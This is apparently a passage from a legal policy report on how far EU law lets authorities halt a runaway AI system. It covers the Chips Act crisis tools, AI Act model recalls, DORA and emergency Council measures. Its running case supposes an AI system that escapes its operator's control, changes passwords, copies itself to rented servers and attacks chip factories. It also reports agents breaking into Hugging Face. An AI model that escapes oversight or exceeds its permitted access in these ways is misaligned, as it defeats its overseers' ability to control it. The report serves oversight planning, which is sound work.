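In a semiconductor crisis, the Chips Act lets the Commission order a company to put one customer's chips ahead of another's. The company can't simply refuse, though it could under the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act. These orders bind the companies that make chips, not the data centres that use them. An order could make a data centre wait longer for new chips, but it couldn't switch off the ones already running. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement, Chips Act 2.0, which would bring more chip companies under these orders and could impose purchasing rules on data centres, but it also contains no power to stop a data centre.

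### When a shortage becomes a crisis

Article 23 of the European Union's Chips Act, adopted in 2023, sets a two-part test for a semiconductor crisis:

1. Serious disruptions in the supply chain, or serious obstacles to trade within the Union, cause significant shortages of chips, intermediate products or materials.
2. These shortages prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products that critical sectors use, to an extent that would seriously harm how those sectors function.

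The Act lists 13 critical sectors, including energy, health, banking, defence and digital infrastructure. A shortage of chips for games consoles would fail the second part of the test however severe it was, but one that left hospitals across Europe unable to repair their scanners might well pass.

Most of the terms in the test are undefined. The law firm Freshfields says in *When Chips Run Short* (2026) that this leaves the Commission considerable room for interpretation, but that the requirement for "concrete and reliable evidence" is a meaningful safeguard. It gives the example of a war, blockade or natural disaster disrupting the manufacturer that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, which would arguably pass the test.

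Only the Council can activate the crisis stage. It decides by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission, which first consults the European Semiconductor Board, on which every member state has a representative. The crisis stage can last up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it more than once, but only if the conditions are still met. All the crisis measures end when the crisis stage does. The Council appears never to have activated it, even when a Dutch order over the chip maker Nexperia led to supply disruptions in 2025.

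The AI system in the running case wouldn't meet the test just by escaping its operator's control, because that wouldn't cause a chip shortage. It might meet the test if it attacked chip factories. Many customers hold some stock, though, so the shortage could take weeks to reach hospitals or power companies. The toolbox would then help to share out the remaining chips, but it wouldn't stop the attack.

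### Three tools and the companies they reach

Once the crisis stage is active, the Commission can ask companies in the semiconductor supply chain about their production capabilities, capacity and current disruptions. A company that intentionally or through gross negligence gives a misleading answer, or misses the deadline without sufficient reason, risks a fine of up to EUR 300,000, or EUR 50,000 if it is a small or medium-sized business. A cloud company that designs its own chips, as Amazon and Google do, is arguably part of this supply chain, but one that only buys finished chips is not. Officials would learn little from the answers about where an AI system is running, because the questions cover how chips are made, not who uses them.

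The second tool is the priority-rated order, which takes precedence over the recipient's other obligations under private or public law. The Commission can send one to three groups of companies:

- operators of plants that the Commission has recognised as "integrated production facilities" or "open EU foundries", which are the first of their kind in the Union
- other semiconductor companies that accepted the possibility of such orders when they received public support
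- semiconductor companies in the Union that are already under a similar order from a foreign government, if that order significantly affects critical sectors.

The second group could grow with public subsidies. The European Commission has approved more than 20 State aid decisions for first-of-a-kind chip facilities, with total public and private investment of over EUR 33 billion, according to its *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*. State aid is support from a national government, which the Commission normally has to approve.

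The order must be a last resort and set a fair price. The Commission must hear the company first, and it can't issue the order if the company is technically unable to carry it out or if doing so would threaten its business. A company that obeys isn't liable to its other customers for breaches of contract that the order made necessary. One that intentionally or through gross negligence disobeys risks a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day, or 0.5% if it is a small or medium-sized business. For a chip maker with an annual turnover of EUR 10 billion, the maximum is roughly

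EUR 10 billion ÷ 365 × 0.015 ≈ EUR 411,000 per working day.

The third tool is common purchasing. If at least two member states ask, the Commission can buy chips for public bodies in critical sectors, on behalf of all member states that want to take part. The Commission is then a large customer, and the Act doesn't oblige a chip maker to sell to it.

None of these tools lets the Commission give a company orders simply because it operates a data centre, or take back chips that a customer has already received.

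### What Chips Act 2.0 would change

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would leave much of this system unchanged. The two-part test, the 12-month limit, the EUR 300,000 fine and the 1.5% daily penalty are already in the 2023 Act.

The main change to the crisis tools is to who must obey priority-rated orders. A new category, "European semiconductor technology initiatives", would replace the two kinds of recognised plant. It would cover chip factories, as well as innovative projects in equipment and materials manufacturing, electronics assembly and some chip design. The orders would also bind "strategic projects", large cross-border ventures that reduce the Union's dependence on foreign suppliers. Companies would still have to apply for either status, so a cloud company couldn't become subject to these orders against its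 will.

The proposal would also let the Commission demand information before a crisis, once there is a risk of serious disruption. It could send these requests to companies along the semiconductor "value chain", a broader term than "supply chain" because it includes building chips into finished products. A cloud company that assembles its own servers could therefore have to answer some questions before a crisis but not during one. Companies that take part in a new platform for sharing supply-chain data would be exempt.

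Article 32 would affect data centres more directly, and it doesn't depend on a crisis. If there was evidence of risks to a sector's chip supply, the Commission could designate the sector as "risk-prone" and recommend precautions. If the sector didn't adequately adopt them, the Commission could make specific measures compulsory, such as keeping a stockpile or buying from two suppliers. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) list "Datacentres, cloud and AI" among the sectors the Commission could designate.

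A stockpiling rule could slow the growth of AI computing a little. If a cloud company had to keep 5% of its 20,000 accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations) in reserve, 1,000 of them would sit in a warehouse. But the company could buy another 1,000 to replace them. The proposal's fines and penalties don't cover breaches of Article 32, so it is unclear how the Commission would enforce such a rule.

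Chips Act 2.0 was still a proposal in early December 2026. It is before Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026). Ministers debated it on 24 September, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026). Freshfields expects the extension of the crisis rules to more companies to be among the more contested parts. By the second quarter of 2027, the Commission plans to publish a blueprint that would set out who does what before and during a semiconductor crisis.

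### Diverting an AI company's accelerators

At present, a priority-rated order could hardly affect the supply of AI accelerators. The European Commission describes the Union as almost entirely dependent on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips. A factory in Taiwan that has never asked for European recognition or support doesn't have to follow the Commission's orders. In Freshfields' example of a disaster at the leading manufacturer, the Council could probably activate the crisis stage, but the Commission could order few companies to make the missing chips.

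This might change in the 2030s. The Commission wants to set up a plant in the Union that combines the most advanced chip-making with advanced packaging, and pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033.

Imagine this plant runs at full scale and produces 1,000 accelerators a week. An AI company that already has 20,000 accelerators in a data centre has ordered 12,000 more, for delivery over 12 weeks. Then a blockade in Asia causes a shortage, and the Council activates the crisis stage. A manufacturer of hospital scanners and a supplier of control systems for electricity grids urgently need a combined 3,000 accelerators of the same type. Both have used up their stocks and can't find another supplier.

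The Commission orders the plant to supply these two companies first, which takes three weeks. After 12 weeks, the AI company has received 9,000 new accelerators instead of 12,000. It has 29,000 in total instead of the planned 32,000, or about 9% fewer. It catches up in week 15. The plant doesn't owe the AI company damages for the delay if it was necessary to obey the order.

The original 20,000 accelerators keep running throughout. If an AI system had escaped its operator's control on those machines, the order would have no effect on it, except perhaps to limit how many new machines it could spread to.

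The diversion would be harder if the AI company had designed the accelerator itself. The plant probably couldn't sell chips made to that company's design to a scanner manufacturer, so it would have to switch production to a different chip, which can take months on an advanced line. The Commission must take the cost and technical effort of such a change into account.

The plant might also be tempted to disobey. If it served the AI company first anyway, the other two companies would get their accelerators about 12 weeks late. With a turnover of EUR 10 billion, the plant's owner would face a maximum penalty of

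60 working days × EUR 411,000 ≈ EUR 24.7 million.

That is about EUR 2,050 for each of the AI company's 12,000 accelerators. Advanced accelerators can cost tens of thousands of euros each, so an AI company in a hurry might pay that much extra. The penalty alone might therefore not make a chip maker obey, though most probably still would because they depend on European governments for subsidies and permits.

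### When the cloud company gets its chips first

The same order could also help a cloud company. Chips Act 2.0 has the same 13 critical sectors as the current Chips Act. The list follows the one in the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services, which counts cloud and data-centre providers as digital infrastructure. A cloud company whose services were at risk because it couldn't replace broken servers might therefore receive chips before a car maker or a games company.

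The proposal leaves some doubt about whether a cloud company could benefit from these orders. Orders may benefit "users of semiconductors" from critical sectors, and the proposal defines a user as a company that produces products containing chips. A cloud company that buys finished servers and rents them out doesn't obviously produce such products. But orders may also benefit companies that supply critical sectors, as a cloud company does when it hosts hospital records. The preamble refers more simply to "entities from critical sectors". A court would probably accept a cloud company as a beneficiary if its services were really at risk and it had taken reasonable precautions against a shortage.

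An AI developer would find it harder to qualify, because AI is on the list of sectors that use chips but not on the list of critical sectors. It could try to qualify as a supplier by showing that hospitals or power companies relied on its models.

The rules on priority-rated orders don't restrict what a beneficiary does with its chips. The cloud company could receive accelerators because hospitals depended on it and then rent some of them to the operator of a dangerous AI system. The Commission can ask for evidence that a company qualifies, and it could try to limit an order to the number of chips the hospitals needed. But once the cloud company has the chips, it normally decides which customers use them.

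### Could the Commission slow AI when there is no shortage?

Without a chip shortage, officials could not lawfully use the toolbox to slow down AI development by sending chips to other customers until a danger has passed. The Council can activate the crisis stage only if both parts of the test are met, and the Commission can use the tools only where necessary to address the semiconductor crisis. A danger from AI, however serious, doesn't satisfy either condition.

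The Union's courts can also annul a measure for "misuse of powers", which means using a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. The chip maker could challenge an order addressed to it. The AI company would find it harder to challenge the same order, because it would normally have to show that the order concerned it directly and individually.

A real shortage that coincided with a danger from AI would be a harder case. The Commission could lawfully give hospitals priority even if it also welcomed the delay to AI companies, as long as the hospitals needed the chips. It couldn't order 10,000 accelerators for hospitals that needed 3,000. But if the quantities were reasonable, an AI company would struggle to prove that the Commission's real aim had been to slow it down.

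AI companies could also cause the shortage themselves. According to the European Commission, demand for the fast memory used with AI chips led manufacturers to make less ordinary memory in 2026, causing severe shortages for European industries. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) forecasts that AI-related components will make up over 70% of the semiconductor market by 2030, so this may well happen again. If such a shortage kept hospitals or power companies from getting essential equipment, the Council could activate the crisis stage, and the Commission could then lawfully put those buyers' orders ahead of AI companies' orders.

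For memory, though, the Commission would have had almost no one to send an order to. The Union has no memory production of its own, and the manufacturers that switched to AI memory are mostly in Asia and the United States.

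## Do EU powers over AI models and banks' IT suppliers come closer?

Two EU laws not written for emergencies come closer in some ways than the crisis laws do to a power to suspend cloud services. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall an AI model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. But the order binds the developer, not the company whose servers run the model. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which protects financial companies against IT failures, does cover the large cloud companies. Its strongest measure requires banks to stop using a cloud service, but the service keeps running for everyone else.

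### How the Commission can recall a model

The AI Act is a regulation with separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of human control. Unlike NIS2 and the Chips Act, the AI Act therefore specifically covers the danger of a runaway AI system.

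The AI Office has three main powers over the providers of these models:

1. It can request documents and information (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives (Article 92). It can do this if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to request access to the model, including the source code.
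3. It can request measures (Article 93). The European Commission's *Article 93* lists compliance with certain duties, steps to reduce a systemic risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any of these steps, but doesn't have to. If, during the dialogue, the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

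The Commission does not always have to use the three powers in sequence, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as designed to escalate that way. Only the steps to reduce a systemic risk require an earlier evaluation, while a withdrawal or recall has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore go straight to a recall in an emergency, but a court would ask why a milder measure would not be enough. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex, providers also have the procedural rights in the Market Surveillance Regulation, an EU law on unsafe products. These normally include at least ten working days to comment, with an exception for urgent cases.

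"Request" is a misleadingly gentle word. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a measure risks a fine. The ceiling is EUR 15 million, or 3% of the provider's yearly turnover worldwide if that comes to more. For a company with a turnover of EUR 100 billion, the maximum is

EUR 100 billion × 0.03 = EUR 3 billion.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. A daily penalty would put more pressure on a company that refused to comply, but it is doubtful whether the Commission can impose one. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting the amount, but it only gives the Commission the power to impose fines.

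The Act defines the recall of an AI system, which includes disabling systems that customers already have, but it doesn't define the recall of a model. If the same meaning applies to models, a recall is close to a shutdown order. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could comply within minutes. But if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone may have downloaded them, and the developer can't disable those copies.

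### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act shortly before that date, postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. It did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models, and the official text of Article 93 shows no amendment. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into line with the Act.

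The Commission has so far preferred to ask questions. It calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogues are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

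The incidents involving OpenAI's agents led the Commission to speak more sharply. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the Union, and what the companies had changed since. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the Union to follow up such requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

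The Commission appears not to have requested a withdrawal or recall by early December 2026. It may also lack the staff to justify one quickly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

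### An urgent order on a doubtful legal basis

The European Commission gave itself a faster way to act in Article 5(3) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and it can act before opening formal proceedings.

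In the running case, if the Commission found that the developer hadn't done enough to prevent a loss of control, it could order the developer to stop offering the model in the Union that same day, without a Council vote or a national authority's approval. None of the crisis laws gives the Commission a power it can use as quickly.

But a court might strike the power down. In April, the technology industry association CCIA Europe (2026) asked the Commission to delete it from the draft. The association argued that the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems, which are finished applications, not the models inside them. It also warned that withdrawing a model could affect many applications built on it, and might be technically unworkable for open-source models. The Commission kept the power but extended the minimum period for replying to preliminary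 findings from 14 days to 21.

CCIA Europe's legal objection is serious, because an implementing act can't add a power that the underlying law lacks. The Commission based this act on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which authorise detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures. The Commission can reply that Article 93 of the AI Act already lets it have a model withdrawn, and that Article 5(3) of the implementing act only makes the procedure faster.

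Enforcement is another weakness. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but doesn't mention interim measures. The Commission would be safer basing an urgent order on Article 93 as well.

### Models that are not for sale

Developers often use their most capable models internally for months before release, and may never release some. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models used only internally.

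The argument against coverage is that Article 2 applies the rules to providers that place a general-purpose model "on the market", and a company that keeps a model to itself doesn't seem to have done that. Article 3 also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

Pistillo's main counterargument relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and permissions before it can do much useful work, so a developer that uses one internally has usually built it into a system already. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems based on weaker, specialised models but not those based on the most capable general-purpose ones.

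The European Commission takes a middle position in its *General FAQ*, where a model also counts as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A model that maintains a public chatbot would probably be covered, while one that only summarises the developer's staff meetings would not. This interpretation doesn't bind the Court of Justice.

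Research is the hardest case because the Act exempts models developed and used solely for "scientific research and development" but doesn't define the term. Pistillo suggests borrowing from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. Under that approach, a model trained to study deception in a laboratory would be exempt, but one that helps build the developer's next commercial model would not.

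The Act also exempts testing done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. OpenAI could rely on this exemption for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, unless those agents used a model already on sale. The Commission could argue that the exemption doesn't cover agents attacking other companies on the open internet, but the text doesn't settle this.

Even if the Act covers a model used only internally, ordering its withdrawal from the market may be the wrong remedy. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the definition of "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A developer that doesn't supply its model to anyone can obey an order to restrict supply without changing anything. The Commission would do better to request steps to reduce a systemic risk, which could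 include ending the internal use, but it can do so only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

The Commission has even less power over stolen copies. If a thief copied a model's weights to rented servers in Finland, the developer would not have supplied that copy and could not turn it off. The Commission could fine the developer for poor security, because providers of models with systemic risk must protect them against theft. It could treat the thief as a provider only if the thief put the model on the market under their own name or trademark. If the model had copied itself to the servers, the Commission could again address only the developer, which could not turn off that copy either.

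### Does a recall bind the cloud company?

A cloud company that kept a model's servers running after a recall wouldn't be infringing the AI Act, because renting servers to a developer doesn't make it the model's provider. Under the definition printed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The Commission's procedural rules mention "the infrastructure used for hosting" a model, but only as something the provider may have to make accessible for an evaluation.

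The order could still work through the developer, depending on where the model runs:

- The developer may run the model on its own servers while the program that carries out its instructions runs in Frankfurt. If the developer withdraws the model from the Union, the program receives no more instructions.
- The developer may also be the cloud company's customer. An order to reduce the risk could then require it to end its rental contract. The AI system may have changed the passwords, but the developer can still telephone the cloud company and prove that it is the customer.
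- The customer may be a logistics firm running a model it downloaded. Article 93 doesn't cover the logistics firm, and the developer has no access to the servers.

A cloud company that develops its own models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do, is a provider of those models. If the runaway system used one of them, the Commission could order the company to recall it, and the company could not plausibly claim that it was unable to turn off its own servers. But the order would apply to the company because it made the model, so it wouldn't cover a competitor's model running on the same company's servers.

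The rules for AI systems go slightly further. They apply the Market Surveillance Regulation, which lets an authority require an online service provider to restrict access to a website or app through which a company offers a dangerous product. The authority can do this only if it has no other effective way to end a serious risk and has already asked for the content to be removed. A cloud host might receive such an order, but the order would cut users off from the website rather than stop the computation behind it, and an AI system that had escaped its operator's control would probably not have a website.

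The Commission may soon use these rules more. In its omnibus, it proposed making the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, according to Christoph. It has since drafted procedural rules for enforcement against AI systems, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on that draft.

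### Making banks leave a cloud company

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, focuses on the cloud company instead. Banks, insurers and stock exchanges depend on a few IT suppliers, and a failure at one of them could disrupt much of the financial system. The EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets therefore designate certain suppliers as critical. They published their first list on 18 November 2025, based on the records financial companies must keep of their IT contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

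The list has 19 suppliers, including large cloud companies and data-centre operators, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). The European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are among them, as National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports. The cloud company in the running case would very likely be on the list.

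One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's Lead Overseer. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes, for instance to the supplier's security. If the supplier refuses to cooperate with a request for information or an inspection, the Lead Overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months. For a company with a turnover of EUR 100 billion, that is

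EUR 100 billion ÷ 365 × 0.01 ≈ EUR 2.7 million per day.

The supplier faces no such penalty for rejecting a recommendation. It has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't.

From then on, pressure on the supplier comes through its customers. FMA's *DORA*, published by the Austrian regulator, explains that financial supervisors tell the companies that use the supplier about the risks identified in the recommendations. If a bank doesn't deal with those risks, its supervisor can warn it that a decision may follow. As a last resort, the supervisor can then make the bank suspend its use of the service, in part or completely, until the risks have been addressed, a power reproduced in Advisera's *Article 42*. The supervisor can also require the bank to end the contract.

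Suppose the Lead Overseer has recommended that the cloud company improve its procedure for isolating dangerous customers, and the company has refused. German and French supervisors eventually order their banks to stop using the company. Moving the banks' payment systems elsewhere can take many months, and the supervisors must allow enough time to do it safely. The cloud company loses valuable customers and may change its mind, but the AI system is still running in Frankfurt, and the banks' departure has freed some of the machines around it.

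The power would be more useful if the AI system's operator were a bank. The supervisor could then order the bank to stop using the account the system runs on, and the bank could ask the cloud company to close it. But Article 42 fits this case badly, because the risk must be one identified in a recommendation to the cloud company, which may have done nothing wrong. Under Article 50, the supervisor can also order a bank to stop conduct that breaches DORA, such as running an IT system without adequate controls. That would be quicker, but it too works only if the operator is a financial company.

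Article 42 could also make a bad situation worse, because suddenly ordering banks to leave a large cloud company could disrupt payments in several countries. Supervisors therefore have good reason to threaten such an order rather than issue it.

### Recalled products and critical infrastructure

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software, contains ordinary recall powers. National authorities can require a manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall a product that poses a significant cybersecurity risk. The Commission can order the same measures across the Union if the case justifies immediate intervention and national authorities haven't dealt with it effectively. Most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027.

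The Act generally doesn't cover renting out servers, because that is a service rather than a product. It covers cloud computing mainly where a product can't perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer is responsible for the cloud service, as with the online service that controls a smart door lock. An authority could recall a flawed program that cloud companies buy to divide their servers among customers, which might force them to take some machines offline. But it would have nothing to recall if the problem were an AI system that a customer was running on sound equipment.

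The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers digital infrastructure, but Article 8 exempts companies in that sector from the directive's duties for critical companies and from its chapter on supervision and enforcement. The directive leaves their security mainly to NIS2, though member states may add stricter national rules.

Member states must still identify the critical companies in the sector. Under NIS2, a company identified as critical is an essential entity whatever its size. A small colocation firm identified this way would therefore come under the stronger NIS2 powers, including the power to issue binding instructions to prevent an incident.

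### Which power comes nearest?

The five questions from the start of the report separate the three laws that allow some kind of order:

| | AI Act, Article 93 | DORA, Article 42 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can the order address? | The model's provider | Banks and other financial companies | Mainly the product's manufacturer |
| What must have happened? | A withdrawal or recall must be necessary and appropriate | A bank has not dealt with a risk identified at its supplier | A product poses a significant cybersecurity risk |
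| Who decides? | The Commission | The bank's supervisor | A national authority, exceptionally the Commission |
| What can it require? | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Suspension of the bank's use of the service | Repair, withdrawal or recall of the product |
| What follows a refusal? | A fine of up to 3% of turnover | Penalties under national law | Fines under national law |

Article 93 of the AI Act comes closest to a suspension order. It lets a single authority demand that a model stop being made available anywhere in the Union, without waiting for a shortage or a declared emergency. DORA explicitly provides for suspension and covers the right cloud companies, but it is too slow and affects the wrong customers, because it can only make financial firms stop using a service.

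A binding instruction under NIS2 would still be more direct for the servers in Frankfurt, once Ireland has a law that allows one. An order under Article 93 would be better if the developer itself can cut the system off, as it can whenever it runs the model on its own machines.

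## What new measures could the Union adopt during an emergency?

The Union could probably adopt a new power to suspend services in about a week, since it acted that quickly against Russia in 2022 and 2025. The best legal basis would be Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the Council take emergency economic measures by majority vote. The Council has also used sanctions to make companies cut off customers, but sanctions require a unanimous vote and a target. A law under Article 114, the basis of NIS2 and the Digital Services Act, would be the least likely to be struck down in court but would take weeks at best.

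| Treaty article | Who proposes | Who decides | Speed of a past measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 122 TFEU, economic emergencies | The Commission | The Council, by qualified majority | 9 days from proposal (Russian assets, 2025) |
| Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) and Article 215 TFEU, sanctions | A member state or the High Representative, then the High Representative and the Commission jointly | The Council, unanimously for the decision and by qualified majority for the regulation | 5 days from the invasion of Ukraine (RT and Sputnik, 2022) |
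| Article 222 TFEU, solidarity clause | The affected member state asks for help | Each government, coordinating in the Council | Never used |
| Article 114 TFEU, internal market | The Commission | Parliament and the Council, the latter by qualified majority | 4 weeks from proposal (vaccine trials, 2020) |

The High Representative is the Union's foreign policy chief. No single government can block a measure that needs only a qualified majority.

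### From electricity savings to frozen assets

Article 122(1) allows the Council to adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation", particularly when a product such as energy is in short supply. Parliament has no vote on them. Article 122(2) covers financial aid to a member state in difficulty, so it could not be used to suspend services. The Council rarely used Article 122 before the pandemic. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, describes a trend towards emergency powers without Parliament that began during the pandemic and grew during the energy crisis.

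In October 2022, three weeks after the Commission's proposal, the Council used Article 122(1) to make every member state cut its electricity use by at least 5% during peak hours that winter. Each government chose the hours and the method. No company had to switch anything off unless its own government required it.

A similar regulation could require governments to reduce the electricity that data centres use, but this would be a poor way to stop one customer. Suppose the Frankfurt site draws 100 megawatts and the AI system uses one of them. The site could meet a 5% reduction target by postponing other customers' overnight jobs, without stopping the AI system.

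The Council went much further on 12 December 2025, when it immobilised the Russian central bank's assets in the Union, worth up to EUR 210 billion. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) binds companies directly. It prohibits any transfer of the assets and requires the financial institutions that hold them to manage the accumulating cash separately and report to the Commission every three months. It also stops Russia from enforcing claims over contracts that the measure disrupts. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the regulation, according to Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp's *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), but they couldn't block it.

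This is the nearest thing to a suspension order that the Council has adopted under Article 122, because it makes private companies stop carrying out a particular customer's instructions. A regulation for the running case might contain this sentence:

> For 14 days, providers of cloud computing and data centre services shall isolate any account or equipment that the Commission identifies as running the AI system described in the Annex.

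The Council could defend this by citing its own argument from 2025 that Russia would spend the money on sabotage and cyberattacks, which would damage the Union's economy. An AI system that was already disrupting ports and payment systems would be damaging the economy much more directly. The order would also last only two weeks, whereas the asset regulation continues until Russia has ended the war, paid reparations and stopped endangering the Union's economy.

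Leichsenring and Popp's main objection to the asset regulation wouldn't apply to a runaway AI system. They argue that the Council disguised a foreign policy sanction as economic policy to get around a veto, which Article 40 TEU forbids. The European Commission had said in its proposal that the regulation and the existing sanctions had different aims and complemented each other. If no foreign government is behind the AI system, an order to isolate it isn't foreign policy, so there is no veto to get around.

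They also object that Article 122 is an exception and has to give way where the treaties contain a more specific legal basis. That objection does apply. For a security duty on cloud companies, the more specific basis is Article 114, which would give Parliament a vote. The Council's best answer may be the 1973 judgment in *Balkan-Import-Export*, in which the Court of Justice accepted the provisional use of Article 122's predecessor because the ordinary procedure for farm policy was too slow. A 14-day order would fit that reasoning well, especially if the Commission proposed a lasting law to Parliament on the same day.

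The order would be harder to justify if the danger were not economic. A system helping someone design a pathogen, for example, might threaten many lives before it affected any market. The Council could predict what an epidemic would cost, but a judge might see the economic argument as a pretext for a public health or security measure. The Council would also have to respect the member states' responsibility for national security.

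The drafters would need to add a penalty. The asset regulation doesn't set one, so the consequences of a breach depend on national law. That may be enough for banks, which supervisors watch closely, but a cloud company in Ireland might face no penalty unless Irish law already provided one or the Council wrote one into the regulation.

### Parliament's case against the defence loans

The Court of Justice may soon narrow or confirm the Council's freedom to act under Article 122. In May 2025 the Council used the article to create SAFE, a programme of up to EUR 150 billion in loans for joint defence purchases, and Parliament challenged this in court that August. The Commission had proposed SAFE on 19 March, so adoption took ten weeks, much longer than for the Russian assets.

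According to the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025), Parliament argues that SAFE is industrial policy for the defence sector and belongs under Article 173 TFEU, which would have made Parliament a co-legislator, and that the Council didn't adequately explain its choice of legal basis. Parliament has nevertheless asked for the programme to continue until the Court decides, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*.

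Eunews reports that the Commission insists Article 122 is the "sole and appropriate legal basis". Chieze, in *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, expects the Court to uphold SAFE, but also sees it as part of a trend towards treating emergency procedures as normal. The Court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

If Parliament wins on its first argument, the Council would find it harder to use Article 122 against a cloud company, because Parliament could argue that cybersecurity belongs under Article 114 just as defence industry belongs under Article 173. But a rapid suspension order is much easier to defend as an emergency measure than five years of loans. If Parliament wins only on its second argument, the ruling would matter less, since the Council could comply by giving fuller reasons.

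The asset regulation is also before the Union's courts, where Russia's central bank is seeking its annulment in case T-150/26 (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). The case could show whether Article 122 supports a ban aimed at one named customer. Leichsenring and Popp think a challenge by an outvoted member state such as Hungary would have had a better chance than one by Russia.

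### How the Council took RT off the air

Sanctions need two legal acts. The Council first adopts a foreign policy decision under Article 29 TEU, normally by unanimity. A regulation under Article 215 TFEU then turns the economic parts into duties that bind companies directly. The Council adopts the regulation by qualified majority, but a single government can block it by vetoing the foreign policy decision.

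The Council adopted both acts on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, to ban the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. Under the ban, quoted in the EU General Court's judgment in *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022), operators may not broadcast the listed outlets' content or "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" broadcasting it, whether by cable, satellite, internet provider, video platform or app. A second paragraph suspends the outlets' licences and their transmission and distribution arrangements.

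The Council thus suspended private contracts across the Union by law, without any authority first having to find that a cable company or an internet provider had done anything wrong. A cloud company that hosted RT's video streams was arguably covered too, because it contributed to the broadcasts.

RT France, a company established near Paris, sued a week after the ban. The court refused to suspend the ban on 30 March and dismissed the case on 27 July. The dismissal was its Grand Chamber's first ruling under the expedited procedure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-125/22* (2022).

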